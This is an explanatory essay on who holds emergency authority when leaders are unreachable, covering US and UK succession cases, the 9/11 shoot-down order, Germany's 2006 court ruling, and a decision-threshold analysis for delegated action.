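Federal departments also plan for the loss of their leaders. FEMA's 2024 directive treats orders of succession and delegations of authority as separate documents with separate requirements. An order of succession must list at least three positions, state what activates it and provide for notifying staff. Where possible, larger departments must include someone who works away from headquarters. If an agency wrote only an order of succession, its new acting head might have no clear authority to sign a contract or release classified information.

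Devolution has its own plan because an agency may lose its headquarters while its director is safe elsewhere. The agency must then move its work without changing who is in charge. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive 1*, which the 2024 directive replaced, already listed all three elements.

These plans mostly operate on a timescale of hours. FEMA's model appointment letter for emergency staff gives them up to 12 hours to start performing essential functions. That is reasonable for paying pensions after a flood, but too slow for responding to an attack that is over in an hour.

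In 2025, new presidential orders set out succession at the departments of Agriculture and Homeland Security. PolicyRisk's *President Decides Who Gets Agriculture's Keys If Boss Disappears* mentions that the Homeland Security list includes the head of FEMA's Region 3, whose office is in Philadelphia. In March of that year, President Trump also ordered a review of national continuity policy, so FEMA's directive may be revised or replaced.

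### Washington, 30 March 1981

John Hinckley shot President Reagan at about 2:27 pm. Reagan was conscious when he reached the hospital, and for most of an hour he could in principle have signed a letter under section 3 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment transferring his powers to the vice president, but nobody asked him to. He was then under general anaesthetic until early evening. Vice President George H. W. Bush was in Texas, on an aircraft without a secure voice line, and did not reach the White House until about 7 pm.

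The White House counsel, Fred Fielding, had drafts ready for both section 3 and section 4. Richard Darman, a presidential aide, took the papers and locked them in his safe, so the cabinet members gathered in the Situation Room never considered them.

Shortly after 4 pm Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told reporters, "As of now, I am in control here, in the White House." He added that he was awaiting Bush's return and was in touch with him. He also wrongly described the secretary of state as next in line after the vice president, when the Speaker and the president pro tempore both came before him. Haig later insisted that he had been talking about who was running the White House that afternoon, not about succession, but that role gave him no presidential power.

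Vice President Bush could not lawfully have exercised the president's powers that afternoon either. Without a letter from Reagan, he needed the signatures of at least seven of the 13 department heads at the time. If they had signed, he would have become acting president while still on his plane, where he would have had trouble giving a secret order.

Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, had more usable authority than anyone else in the room. He could raise the readiness of American forces himself, and he moved bomber crews closer to their aircraft. Haig had just told the press that no alert measures were under way, and the two men argued about it. But Weinberger did not have the authority to order a nuclear strike. If Bruce Blair is right that nuclear pre-delegation lasted into the late 1980s, some generals may have had conditional permission to respond to an attack while the vice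 president had no power to order anything.

Reagan's staff held back from a formal declaration because they expected him to recover and because it might have alarmed the public and foreign governments. Their choice did no harm because no other crisis occurred. If one had, the quickest lawful way to transfer power would have been to take the papers out of Darman's safe and start collecting signatures.

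### The Pentagon, January 2024

Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defense, went into hospital on 1 January 2024 with complications from cancer surgery. He told his security officer that he was keeping his authority and that nobody was to be notified, according to the evidence the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found most convincing. The next afternoon doctors moved him to intensive care, where his staff could not bring him a secure telephone.

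The transfer itself was fast. At 1:54 pm the security officer texted that Austin had moved to intensive care. A military assistant consulted Austin's doctor and then called Lieutenant General Ronald Clark, the secretary's senior military assistant. At 2:16 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, got a text saying that she was about to receive certain authorities. She was on leave in Puerto Rico with secure communications and replied two minutes later. The transfer took effect at 2:22, 28 minutes after the first message.

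Nobody could say afterwards who had decided to transfer Austin's authority to Hicks. Clark first told investigators, "I made the decision." In a second interview he said he hadn't, and that the loss of secure communications had been "a trigger". The staff told Hicks only that there was a medical situation. She and the White House both learned on 4 January that Austin was in hospital. His staff had wrongly assumed that medical personnel had already told the White House.

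In law Hicks held more power than she or the staff realised. In 2021 Austin had given her a standing delegation of every power the law allowed him to delegate, so she could exercise most of his powers at any time. The others, including his functions in the military chain of command, stay with the secretary until he "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, when they pass automatically to a Senate-confirmed deputy. Whatever the staff thought they had transferred, Hicks was therefore acting secretary of defense and could have given any order Austin could until he resumed his powers on the evening of 5 January. President Biden could also have given orders without going through the secretary's office, because the chain of command runs through the secretary "unless otherwise directed by the President".

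So somebody was always entitled to act. The danger was that Hicks did not know the extent of her authority, and neither did the people who might have needed her orders. Christine Wormuth, the secretary of the army, was next in line after Hicks and did not know that either.

A Pentagon official quoted by The New York Sun replied that there had been no break in command and control. The inspector general, Robert Storch, agreed that the handling of the case had not harmed operations, but concluded in *Review of the Responsibilities and Actions* (2025) that it had raised the risk unnecessarily. His judgment seems right, since nobody tested the arrangement during the week it was in place.

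Austin also resumed his duties informally, without consulting his doctors. On 6 and 8 January he had procedures under moderate sedation, after written advice to avoid work requiring full mental ability for 24 hours. The investigators found no sign that anyone considered transferring his authority again.

The Pentagon wrote new rules in May 2024. Drivers, guards and office staff must now report when the defense secretary is admitted to a hospital for possible incapacity or loses secure communications. Someone in the line of succession must consult the department's general counsel and then confirm that the secretary cannot do the job. The inspector general still wanted clearer medical criteria and made 20 recommendations, all of which Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted. His successor, Pete Hegseth, approved a new edition of the deputy's charter, *DoD Directive 5105.02, Deputy Secretary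 of Defense* (2025), in March 2025.

### London, April 2020

Britain has no statute on prime-ministerial succession. When doctors moved Boris Johnson to intensive care with Covid-19 on 6 April 2020, he asked Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary and first secretary of state, to deputise for him "where necessary". Johnson left intensive care three days later and returned to work on 27 April.

Raab did not become prime minister, since only the monarch can appoint one. He chaired meetings and spoke for the government, but he did not gain the prime minister's power to choose and dismiss ministers. His authority rested on Johnson's request and the cabinet's willingness to go along with it.

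This mattered less than an American might expect, because British statutes give few powers to the prime minister and most to "the Secretary of State", meaning any of the senior ministers with that title. For example, Raab announced on 16 April that the lockdown rules would continue, but the legal duty to review them lay with a secretary of state, in practice the health secretary, Matt Hancock. Hancock could have reviewed them even if Raab had been ill too. Other ministers could also have made emergency regulations.

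It was less clear who could order the use of military force. Governments use force under the royal prerogative, and by convention the prime minister leads the decision. Downing Street said that Raab and the National Security Council could respond to threats. Asked whether Raab had control of the nuclear deterrent, Michael Gove, another minister, said only that there were well-developed protocols. The historian Peter Hennessy has written that prime ministers secretly name deputies for nuclear decisions, an arrangement separate from the letters of last resort carried on submarines.

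Johnson was awake and able to make the request. If he had collapsed without speaking to anyone, the cabinet would have had to agree on a stand-in and the civil service would have had to accept the choice. The cabinet would probably have settled on Raab within hours, but one with two rivals of equal rank might have needed longer.

### Alive, well and out of contact

Reagan, Austin and Johnson were all ill. A healthy president whose aircraft has lost its communications is harder to fit into the rules.

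Section 4 of the 25th Amendment arguably covers a president who cannot be reached. It refers to a president who is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office" and does not mention illness. John Feerick, a lawyer who helped draft the amendment, read inability broadly enough to include a president kidnapped by an enemy. That reading might also include a president who has been out of contact for a long time.

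A kidnapping can last for weeks, but a communications failure may last only 20 minutes. By the time the vice president had reached eight department heads, the president would probably be reachable again. To resume his powers, he would then have to declare in writing that he was able to serve, and the vice president and cabinet would have four days to dispute it. Nobody would start that process over a brief communications failure. The gap is therefore mainly practical, because even on the broad reading of the law, succession is too slow for these emergencies.

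Since January 2024, the Pentagon's notices have included a template for an "unexpected loss of secure communications" or any other circumstance in which the defense secretary may be unreachable. In those cases, the deputy becomes acting secretary. The inspector general expressly left open whether being unreachable also counts as "incapacitation", which staff must report to the White House within minutes.

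Congress could write a similar rule for the presidency, but it would be a bad idea. If a secretary and a deputy both claim to be in charge, the president can settle the dispute with one telephone call, but a president and a vice president have no superior who could do the same. A rule that transferred the whole presidency whenever contact failed would also reward anyone who could cut the president's communications. And it would transfer the power to pardon and to appoint judges even if the emergency required only one order.

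The remaining option is delegation, which can be limited to the order of succession. In the United States, a president could not use the general delegation statute to give the vice president emergency powers, because the vice president is neither a department head nor a Senate-confirmed appointee. The secretary of defense or of homeland security would be an easier choice under the statute, though neither is elected.

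### Proving who is in charge

A lawful successor also has to convince the people who carry out orders that he or she holds the authority to give them. The military rules in force in 2001, quoted in the 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, defined the national command authority as the president and the secretary of defense "or their duly deputized alternates or successors". An officer on a night shift has no obvious way to check whether someone claiming to be an alternate or successor was duly deputized.

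Codes can show that a message came from a person who holds the right card, but not that eight department heads signed a declaration or that everyone higher in the line of succession is dead. In 1981 FBI agents collected Reagan's clothes as evidence and took his authentication card with them. For a while the FBI had the card, Reagan was unconscious and the vice president had no authority to act for him.

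The 25th Amendment requires declarations to be sent to two congressional leaders, but doesn't require anyone to tell the armed forces. Even when a department tries to notify commanders, it can fail to reach them. When Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin returned to hospital in February 2024, the Pentagon sent its first notice to two former commanders instead of their successors, and to two email addresses that no longer worked. The notice omitted that his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, was acting secretary. A second notice 48 minutes later included this but not the reason for the transfer of authority. The two defunct addresses were still on the list in June.

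After a disaster in Washington, the confusion could be much worse. Suppose the secretary of agriculture is the most senior survivor anyone can find at noon, takes the oath and orders a military response. At four o'clock, rescuers find the Speaker, who resigns from the House and takes over. Commanders would have served two acting presidents in one afternoon, and the two might disagree about the response. Delegating authority to a named post in advance avoids some of this confusion, because the holder and the people who must obey can exchange codes and rehearse before an emergency.

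### The Continuity of Government Commission

The best-known critic of the succession law is the Continuity of Government Commission, a private panel set up after the September 11 attacks by two Washington research institutes, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution. The commission's first concern in its 2009 report on the presidency was that everyone in the line of succession works in or near Washington, and it wanted Congress to add successors who live elsewhere.

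One objection is that the government already keeps a "designated survivor" away from the State of the Union address and similar gatherings, and moved some successors to safety on 11 September. But that custom protects only against an attack on a scheduled event, and a surprise attack could come on any day. A better objection is that the public might not accept an unfamiliar official as president. This is true, but the line already includes the secretary of veterans affairs, whom few people could name.

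The commission also wanted to remove the congressional leaders from the line of succession. The Constitution lets Congress choose which "Officer" will act as president, and James Madison doubted that legislators were officers in that sense. The law professors Akhil and Vikram Amar argued in 1995 that the present law is unconstitutional for this reason. John Manning, another law professor, answered that they had not proved it, and defenders of the law point out that Congress put its own leaders in the line as early as 1792. The commission was also concerned that the presidency could pass to the other party if a president died. For eight weeks in late 1973, Richard Nixon had no vice president, and Carl Albert, the Democratic Speaker of the House, was next in line.

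President Truman had made the opposing case in 1945, arguing that an elected official should be next in line. He had no vice president, so the next in line was the secretary of state, whom he had appointed, and he thought it undemocratic for a president to choose his successor. His argument is reasonable when the question is who should govern for the rest of a term. But in the first hour of an emergency, doubt about whether the Constitution allows the Speaker to succeed is a serious problem, because an officer who receives the Speaker's order may hesitate or ask a lawyer.

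The commission's case against bumping is stronger than the case for it, which is that an elected leader should be able to replace an appointed one. Changing commanders during an attack is a serious drawback, and an acting president who expects to be displaced has less authority from the start.

The commission also objected that no procedure exists for a president and vice president who are both disabled. Congress could write one by ordinary statute. Some lawyers prefer to leave the decision to those present, since any fixed procedure for removing two leaders at once could be abused. Those present would still have to decide what to do, and the closest example of how that might go is the afternoon of Haig's press conference.

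## The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush was healthy but hard to reach. He was in Florida and then on Air Force One, where the line to the White House kept cutting out. Shortly after 10 am, in the bunker under the White House, Vice President Dick Cheney told a military aide that fighters could shoot down a hijacked airliner heading for Washington. The airliner, United 93, had already crashed in Pennsylvania.

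Arguments about this order tend to confuse three questions, which are who had the legal authority to give it, whether Bush had authorised Cheney to give it, and whether it reached a pilot who could act on it. It may well be true both that Cheney had Bush's permission and that the order had no effect.

### The rules before the attack

The plan for a hijacking assumed there would be time to seek approval. Staff explained it at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004). An air traffic controller would alert a supervisor, and the report would go up to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian agency that runs air traffic control. A hijack coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort, and the command centre would seek approval from the office of the secretary of defense. The fighters would then follow five miles behind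 the airliner and watch it. The plan did not provide for intercepting the airliner or shooting at it.

In August 2003, commissioner Richard Ben-Veniste asked where the government had written down that the president held shoot-down authority. The commission's staff replied in a preliminary paper that they had not found a clear source. A Pentagon lawyer knew of nothing in the statutes on the armed forces, and the commission's own general counsel guessed that the answer was in National Security Council papers. Two staff members thought the authority came from the president's role as commander in chief. That is probably right, but it leaves open what a colonel may do when the president is on an aircraft with a poor connection.

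The staff then turned to the rules of engagement, the orders that set when armed forces may use force and who may permit it. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that defends North American airspace, had different rules for peacetime, a transition to war, and war. The rules that applied depended mainly on DEFCON, the military alert scale, which runs from 5 (normal) to 1 (highest).

Under the peacetime rules, at DEFCON 5 and 4, NORAD's commander kept the power to declare an aircraft hostile and order fighters to engage it. A "hostile force" could be civilian, and the definition mentioned terrorists. The transition rules, which applied from DEFCON 3 upwards, gave the same power in an emergency to officers whose titles are redacted, if they judged that an actual attack was under way. NORAD's commander could order the wartime rules at DEFCON 1, and they took effect automatically if he declared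 an air defence emergency at any alert level. A regional or sector commander could also bring them into force locally by declaring a red warning.

On this reading General Ralph Eberhart, who commanded NORAD, could have ordered a shoot-down without asking anyone. The 9/11 Commission staff were more cautious, writing that the authority "may have existed" below the president and the secretary of defense, depending on how officers interpreted events. They noted that NORAD's rules seemed to be written for an attack from offshore, although they did not exclude one from inside the country. The Joint Chiefs' general rules suggested that no such authority existed, because they left the use of force inside the United States in peacetime to case-by-case decisions. The staff had also not yet seen the transcript of the main military conference call.

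Bush and Cheney took a simpler view when the commission interviewed them in April 2004. Asked whether the Defense Department had authority before the attacks to shoot down hijacked planes, both said it had none, according to *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States*, a record by the commission's executive director (Zelikow, 2004).

The rules allowed commanders to engage hostile aircraft, but nobody seems to have decided beforehand whether an airliner full of passengers could count as one. In practice, this unclear authority had much the same effect as none. Eberhart did not try to use it. At 9:40, with both towers of the World Trade Center burning and the Pentagon just hit, Pentagon staff logged that he was not declaring an air defence event and wanted more information. The commission later thought it unlikely that NORAD would have shot down an airliner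 without authorisation from higher up.

Cheney had no place in the military chain of command, but the rules allowed for deputies, and a president could perhaps appoint one by telephone. Cheney's authority therefore depended on what Bush had said to him.

### What Bush told Cheney

Bush and Cheney both said that Bush approved shooting down hijacked airliners before Cheney gave any order. According to Zelikow, Bush told the commissioners, "Look, he didn't give orders without my permission." Cheney said he was in the bunker when they discussed it, before 10:00, in their third call of the morning. Bush thought he had been on Air Force One, on the tarmac or on the steps up to the plane. He had trained as a fighter pilot in the Texas Air National Guard and remembered talking about how a pilot would feel on getting such an order.

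Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, sat beside Cheney in the bunker. She remembered hearing him tell Bush that fighter patrols were up and that "they're going to want to know what to do", and then say "Yes sir." Cheney's military aide believed Cheney and Bush had spoken but did not hear what they said.

No record of this call has turned up. Cheney's wife, Lynne, and his chief of staff, Lewis Libby, were both taking notes nearby, but neither recorded the call. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* reported in June 2004 that Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice chairman, told reporters "there's no documentary evidence" for it. The missing record is weaker evidence against the call than it would otherwise be, because the commission considered the records of that morning incomplete.

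Cheney's timing is doubtful too. He said two logs recorded him reaching the bunker at 9:44. But he also remembered his wife joining him in the tunnel on the way there, and the Secret Service logged her arrival at the White House at 9:52. Notes from the time place him on a telephone in the tunnel at 9:55. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, the chapter of its final report that covers the morning, concludes that he arrived in the bunker at about 9:58. Air Force One had taken off four minutes earlier. So if Bush gave his permission in a call to the bunker, he was already in the air, and his memory of the tarmac or the steps must come from an earlier conversation.

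Some time between 10:10 and 10:15, Cheney cleared fighters to engage, and he did so again a few minutes later when the aide returned. Joshua Bolten, the deputy White House chief of staff, then suggested that Cheney call Bush to confirm the order. Cheney called at 10:18, and at 10:20 Bush's press secretary noted that the president had authorised a shoot-down if necessary.

Sceptics take Bolten's suggestion as a sign that Cheney had acted alone, and Bolten did tell the commission that he had heard no earlier discussion between Cheney and Bush. But in the Miller Center's oral history *He Very Calmly Issued the Order* (2016), he said he had presumed they had already talked about it. He also recalled that the aide asked twice for confirmation, partly because Cheney was so calm that the aide wondered whether he had understood the question.

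One later exchange slightly supports Cheney's account. At 10:41 Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, told him he was recommending a move to DEFCON 3. Cheney agreed but told Rumsfeld to let Bush decide. He evidently knew that some decisions were not his, which suggests he thought he already had permission for the shoot-down. But Bolten's prompt may also have made him more careful.

The notes of the 2004 interview became public in November 2022, nearly a decade after the first appeal for their release (Han, 2022, *9/11 Commission's 2004 Interview of Bush and Cheney Declassified*). Nobody recorded the interview, and The Intercept (2022) described the notes as the only known official record of it. The notes add detail but prove little, because they are not verbatim, the interview took place more than two and a half years after the attacks, and Bush and Cheney were interviewed together,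 so each could hear what the other remembered.

The call probably took place. Rice's memory of it is specific, and the commission thought it would have come before 10:10 to 10:15. But even if Bush's account is right, Cheney did more than relay an order. Bush had approved shooting down hijacked airliners in general, and Cheney decided that this aircraft was one of them. United 93 had already crashed by then, and the reports he relied on may have come from a display of its projected path. Bush had left that judgment to him, and neither man later described any conditions on it.

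The aide in the bunker had only the vice president's word that Bush had authorized the shoot-down. If Bush had not given permission, his confirmation at 10:18 approved the order a few minutes after Cheney gave it. If a fighter had shot down an airliner in those minutes, Bush's approval would have come too late to save the passengers, though it would still have protected Cheney.

### From the bunker to the cockpits

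The fighters over Washington had come from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia. They took orders from NORAD's Northeast sector in upstate New York, which reported to a regional headquarters in Florida, which reported to Eberhart's headquarters in Colorado.

| Time | White House and Pentagon | Air traffic control and air defence |
|---|---|---|
| 9:28 | | Hijackers probably take over United 93 |
| 9:34 | | FAA headquarters learns of the hijacking |
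| 10:03 | | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:07 | | The Northeast sector first hears of the hijacking |
| 10:10 | | The sector tells the Langley pilots they may not shoot |
| 10:12 | Pentagon staff log Cheney's clearance | |
| 10:16 | Pentagon staff log it again, in broader terms | The Florida headquarters notes that peacetime rules still apply |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls Bush to confirm | |
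| 10:31 | | The Florida headquarters sends the clearance to the sectors |
| 10:39 | Cheney tells Rumsfeld that the pilots have the order | The Langley pilots do not have it |
| 10:46 | The Pentagon declares DEFCON 3 | NORAD's transition rules take effect |

The sources differ by a few minutes on when Cheney spoke, but this is not a real conflict because the times on the Pentagon's conference call are accurate only to within three minutes. The two entries for 10:16 are also compatible, since the Pentagon had Cheney's clearance but the officers in Florida did not. The western sector had asked at 10:11 which rules it was working under, and at 10:26 Florida told it that peacetime rules still applied and that the national authorities were "working modifications".

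One untimed entry in a NORAD log doesn't fit the other evidence. It records a direction from the vice president that "any threat aircraft over DC may be engaged". The commission's staff placed it between 9:25 and 9:33 and called it an anomaly. If that timing were right, Cheney would have given the order from his office before the Secret Service evacuated him and before American 77 hit the Pentagon. No witness describes this. An officer may have added the line later where there was space, and a single untimed entry shouldn't outweigh the rest.

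The conditions for shooting down an aircraft also changed as people relayed the order. At 10:12 fighters could shoot down an aircraft if they confirmed that hijackers had seized it. By 10:16 the clearance covered any aircraft inbound to Washington without authorization. The 10:31 message, which Major General Larry Arnold sent from Florida, covered aircraft that did not respond. The second and third versions, unlike the first, would have allowed fighters to shoot down a light aircraft with a broken radio. Nobody had written the conditions down beforehand, so each person who relayed them used his own words.

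When Arnold's message reached the Northeast sector, one officer read it out as permission to shoot, and a controller replied that the director of operations was "saying no". The sector's commander told the 9/11 Commission that he did not pass the order on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers said they were unsure what the pilots would, or should, do with the order. The Langley pilots' only instruction was to identify each aircraft's type and tail number. They did not know that the threat came from airliners, and when the lead pilot saw the Pentagon on fire, he thought of Russian cruise missiles.

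Leaders in Washington believed otherwise. Cheney told Rumsfeld at 10:39 that fighters had "already taken a couple of aircraft out". Bush wrote in his memoirs that he also thought at first that a fighter had shot down United 93 (Bohn, 2022, *Dramatic new details released of Bush, Cheney dealing with 9/11 attacks*).

The hesitation may have prevented a disaster. At about 10:30, people in the bunker received a report of another hijacked plane five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to shoot down the aircraft, which was actually a medical helicopter. That afternoon in Nebraska, officers asked Bush for permission to shoot down a flight from Madrid, and minutes later told him that it had landed in Madrid.

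If the passengers of United 93 had not fought back, even a pre-delegation might not have saved Washington. The commission estimated that the plane would have arrived between 10:13 and 10:23. Cheney's clearance reached the sector at 10:31, at least eight minutes too late. An officer in New York with clear authority could have acted from 10:07, when he first heard of the hijacking, and would have had between 6 and 16 minutes. But his staff never found United 93 on radar, and he would still have had to brief the pilots and get them to the plane.

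The worst delay came before anyone needed permission to shoot. FAA headquarters knew about United 93 for 33 minutes before NORAD's air defence sector did. At 9:49 the FAA's national command centre in Virginia asked headquarters whether to think about scrambling aircraft. Headquarters replied, "Oh, God, I don't know." Nobody there asked for military help. NORAD had nine minutes' warning of the first hijacked airliner and none of the other three, so even a well-drafted grant of authority would have made little difference that morning.

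### The pilots from Andrews

A second group of fighters, from the District of Columbia Air National Guard, took off from Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland under different orders. The unit was not part of NORAD's alert force. Its commander, General David Wherley, had heard that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air. He reached an agent who was relaying instructions from a colleague at the White House, and the colleague said they came from Cheney.

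Wherley's pilots, flying from Andrews, had orders to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. He translated this as "weapons free", which leaves the decision to shoot to the pilot. The Langley pilots over the same city were not allowed to shoot at all. NORAD's headquarters did not know that the Andrews fighters were there, and Bush and Cheney told the commission that they hadn't known either.

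*Interview with Major John Daniel Caine, USAF* (Kara, 2004) records the recollections of one of these pilots, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025. Caine said that the Secret Service had no authority to launch fighters, though he agreed that the rules had probably come through it. As he understood them, pilots could stop any hijacked aircraft from reaching the area around the White House, but would identify it by eye before shooting. Wherley recalled briefing Lieutenant Colonel Marc Sasseville but not Caine, whereas Sasseville did not remember getting any rules until he was in the air.

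Sasseville had permission to shoot, but he too had taken off without missiles and later had to land to collect some. During this time the Langley pilots were armed but did not have permission to shoot.

Wherley's improvisation shows how quickly an order can move when people skip the chain of command, but it also shows the drawbacks. Caine worried that an Andrews fighter and a Langley fighter might collide while chasing the same target. If an Andrews pilot had shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators would have had to trace the order through two Secret Service agents on the telephone.

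### Keeping leaders alive and keeping them in touch

At 9:59 an officer at the White House asked the Pentagon to begin continuity-of-government measures, the plans for keeping leaders alive and in office through an attack. The Secret Service had already taken Cheney underground, and officials moved the Speaker of the House out of the city. Cheney had spent a lot of time in the 1980s rehearsing these plans for nuclear war, and he thought they had worked pretty well.

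The continuity plans worked for succession, which was not needed that day, but were less helpful for making decisions. Bush wanted to return to Washington, but Cheney and the Secret Service persuaded him to stay away, and Air Force One took off without a destination, aiming only to reach high altitude. This protected him but left him on a plane with unreliable telephones and poor television reception.

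After American 77 hit the Pentagon, Rumsfeld went out to the parking lot to help with the rescue, and he did not reach the building's command centre until shortly before 10:30. Bush tried to telephone him, but for a while nobody could find him. They spoke briefly just after 10:00 but did not discuss shooting down airliners. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs was abroad, and Eberhart was travelling to his operations centre when Cheney's clearance came through. A plan that gives authority to a named person therefore has to keep that person reachable as well as alive.

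The White House later tried to limit the time Bush and Cheney spent there together. The lawyers had also talked about the 25th Amendment. In 2004, Bush's counsel said that they had defined presidential incapacity, "at least on paper".

### The order to land every plane

The order with the greatest effect that morning came from an air traffic manager. At 9:25, while executives at FAA headquarters were still discussing whether to halt take-offs nationwide, the agency's command centre in Virginia halted them. When its staff learned from the news at 9:42 that a plane had struck the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. It was his first day in the job, and nobody had ever given such an order. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

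Cheney told the 9/11 Commission that Norman Mineta, the secretary of transportation, had told the FAA to ground the planes. The commission credited Sliney instead, relying on a transcript from the command centre.

Sliney's order was about as drastic as an order to civil aviation can be, but he was well placed to give it. He ran the office that managed the country's air traffic, so he had the information and his order went straight to the controllers who would carry it out. If he had been wrong, the harm would have been stranded passengers, lost money and some extra risk from landing so many planes at once, and he could then have let them take off again. Larry Arnold made a similar choice at about 8:45, when he told the Northeast sector to scramble fighters and "get permission later". Fighters can return to base. The officers who received the shoot-down order were not willing to act first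 and ask afterwards, as Arnold had been.

The landing order couldn't stop United 93, because the hijackers would not obey air traffic control. But it meant that any aircraft still flying towards Washington an hour later was much more likely to be a threat, a military flight or an ambulance helicopter.

### Who may order a shoot-down now

Within weeks Bush had pre-delegated the decision. According to press reports in late September 2001, Arnold, for the continental United States, and the Air Force general commanding in Alaska could order fighters to shoot down an airliner threatening a city. They could act only as a last resort, when there was no time to reach Bush, Rumsfeld or Eberhart. The Pacific commander had similar authority for Hawaii. Eisenhower's pre-delegation had taken almost the same form, but this time the government let the public know about it.

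The full rules are secret, so outsiders cannot check exactly what triggers the authority or whether the same posts still hold it. An incident on 11 May 2005 gives some idea of how the rules worked. A small Cessna whose pilots were lost flew to within about three miles of the White House, and officials evacuated the building and the Capitol. Rumsfeld had reportedly given permission to shoot the plane down if necessary, but it turned away after fighters dropped flares. Bush was cycling in Maryland with his security detail and could have been reached, but his staff did not tell him until after his ride. The White House defended this by saying that officials had followed the procedures.

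### The German ruling

Germany passed its Aviation Security Act in January 2005, two years after a man stole a motor glider and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. The act let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Six people who flew often, one of them an airline captain, challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the power on 15 February 2006.

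The court ruled partly on the division of powers, holding that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in this kind of domestic emergency. In the more famous part of the ruling, it held that a state which kills innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats the passengers as mere objects, violating their human dignity, which the constitution protects absolutely. The court found that the right to life would not rule out shooting down an aircraft with only attackers on board, or with nobody on board.

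The court held that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, so the state could not justify shooting down the plane on the grounds that the passengers would die anyway. It also rejected the idea that people who board a plane accept the risk of their own government shooting it down. It held that the state may use only means the constitution allows, even to meet a duty to protect the people on the ground.

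The court's doubts about the facts matter even to a reader who rejects this moral argument. A pilots' union had warned that officials on the ground would seldom know for certain what was happening in a cockpit, and the court thought they might have to decide on mere suspicion. The record of 11 September supports that concern, since Cheney gave his first order against a plane that had already crashed and a later one against an ambulance helicopter.

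In 2012 the German court's two chambers, sitting together, accepted that the armed forces could use military weapons at home in a catastrophe, but did not change the protection of passengers. In 2013 the court ruled that only the full federal cabinet could decide on such a deployment, and that the defence minister could not do it alone even when time was short. The cabinet could not easily meet in the minutes before a hijacked airliner reached its target. Franz Josef Jung, then defence minister, had said in 2007 that he would give the order to shoot anyway if he had no other way to protect the public, and some air force pilots replied that they would refuse.

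## False alarms, missed alarms and where to set the threshold

The medical helicopter that Cheney wanted shot down on 11 September was a false alarm. FAA headquarters made the opposite mistake, a missed alarm, when it knew about United 93 for 33 minutes without asking for military help. Anyone who holds emergency authority risks both errors. Waiting for more proof makes a false alarm less likely but increases the risk of acting too late.

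### How sure a holder should be

Suppose a holder who cannot reach the leader must act now or not at all. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real. *L* is the net loss that acting now would avoid if it is real, and *C* is the net loss from acting if it is a false alarm. On average, acting avoids a loss of *pL* and causes a loss of *(1 − p)C*, so it beats waiting when

*p > C / (C + L)*

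In the invented hospital case, suppose that disconnecting the network by mistake does 50 units of harm (C), and that disconnecting it during a real attack prevents 450 (L). The threshold is 50/500, or 10%, so the duty director should disconnect the hospitals if the chance of a real attack is above 10%, even if the alarm is probably false. If C were nine times L, the threshold would be 90%, and the director should disconnect them only when nearly certain that the attack is real.

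The formula assumes that all the losses can be measured on one scale. The German court refused to weigh airline passengers' lives in this way, and a drafter who agrees with the court would forbid the act whatever the value of p.

It is easy to overestimate p because real emergencies are rare. Suppose an attack occurs on one day in 1,000, and a monitoring team detects 90% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. Over 100,000 days, the team would detect 90 attacks and raise 999 false alarms. After an alarm, p is therefore 90/1,089, or about 8%, which is below even the 10% threshold. A director told that the team detects 90% of attacks might easily assume that p is 90%.

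### What reversibility changes

An act that the holder can quickly undo has a lower C. Suppose disconnecting the hospitals does 10 units of harm at once and another 10 for every hour they stay disconnected. If the director can reconnect them after four hours, C is 50 and the threshold is 10%, as before. If reconnecting takes one hour, the threshold drops to about 4%, and if it takes a day, it rises to 36%. So a drafter can justify a more sensitive trigger by making the act easier to reverse. Reconnecting doesn't undo the initial 10 units of harm, though, since some patients will have missed an operation.

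The formula also applies only at the last moment when acting would still work. If waiting five minutes would bring better evidence and still leave time to act, the holder should wait.

### When the leader would have judged better

A leader with advisers and intelligence reports may be better than a duty officer at telling real emergencies from false ones. For example, if 20 of 100 warnings were real, the officer might act on 18 real warnings and 16 false ones, while the leader might act on 19 real warnings and 4 false ones.

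| | Net loss avoided if the holder decides | Net loss avoided if the leader decides |
|---|---|---|
| L = 450, C = 50 | 7,300 | 8,350 |
| L = 450, C = 450 | 900 | 6,750 |

A government that always waits for the leader gets only a share of the right-hand figure if nobody acts while the leader is out of reach. When mistakes do little harm, it has to reach the leader in time for 87% of warnings to do as well as a government that always lets the holder of delegated authority decide. That requirement falls to 13% when a mistake does as much harm as a real emergency.

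If a pre-delegation takes effect only when the leader cannot be reached, the holder decides only when the leader can't. A drafter who omits that condition loses the difference between the two columns, which is greatest for the most damaging acts.

### More holders and joint consent

As in the Pacific, every extra person who holds the authority adds to the risk that somebody acts wrongly. If ten people hold it and each has an independent 1% chance per year of acting wrongly, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

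The usual remedy is to require two people to agree, as the rules for handling nuclear weapons do. Suppose each person, judging alone, acts on 1% of false alarms and misses 10% of real emergencies.

| Who must agree | False alarms acted on | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 1% | 10% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 19% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |

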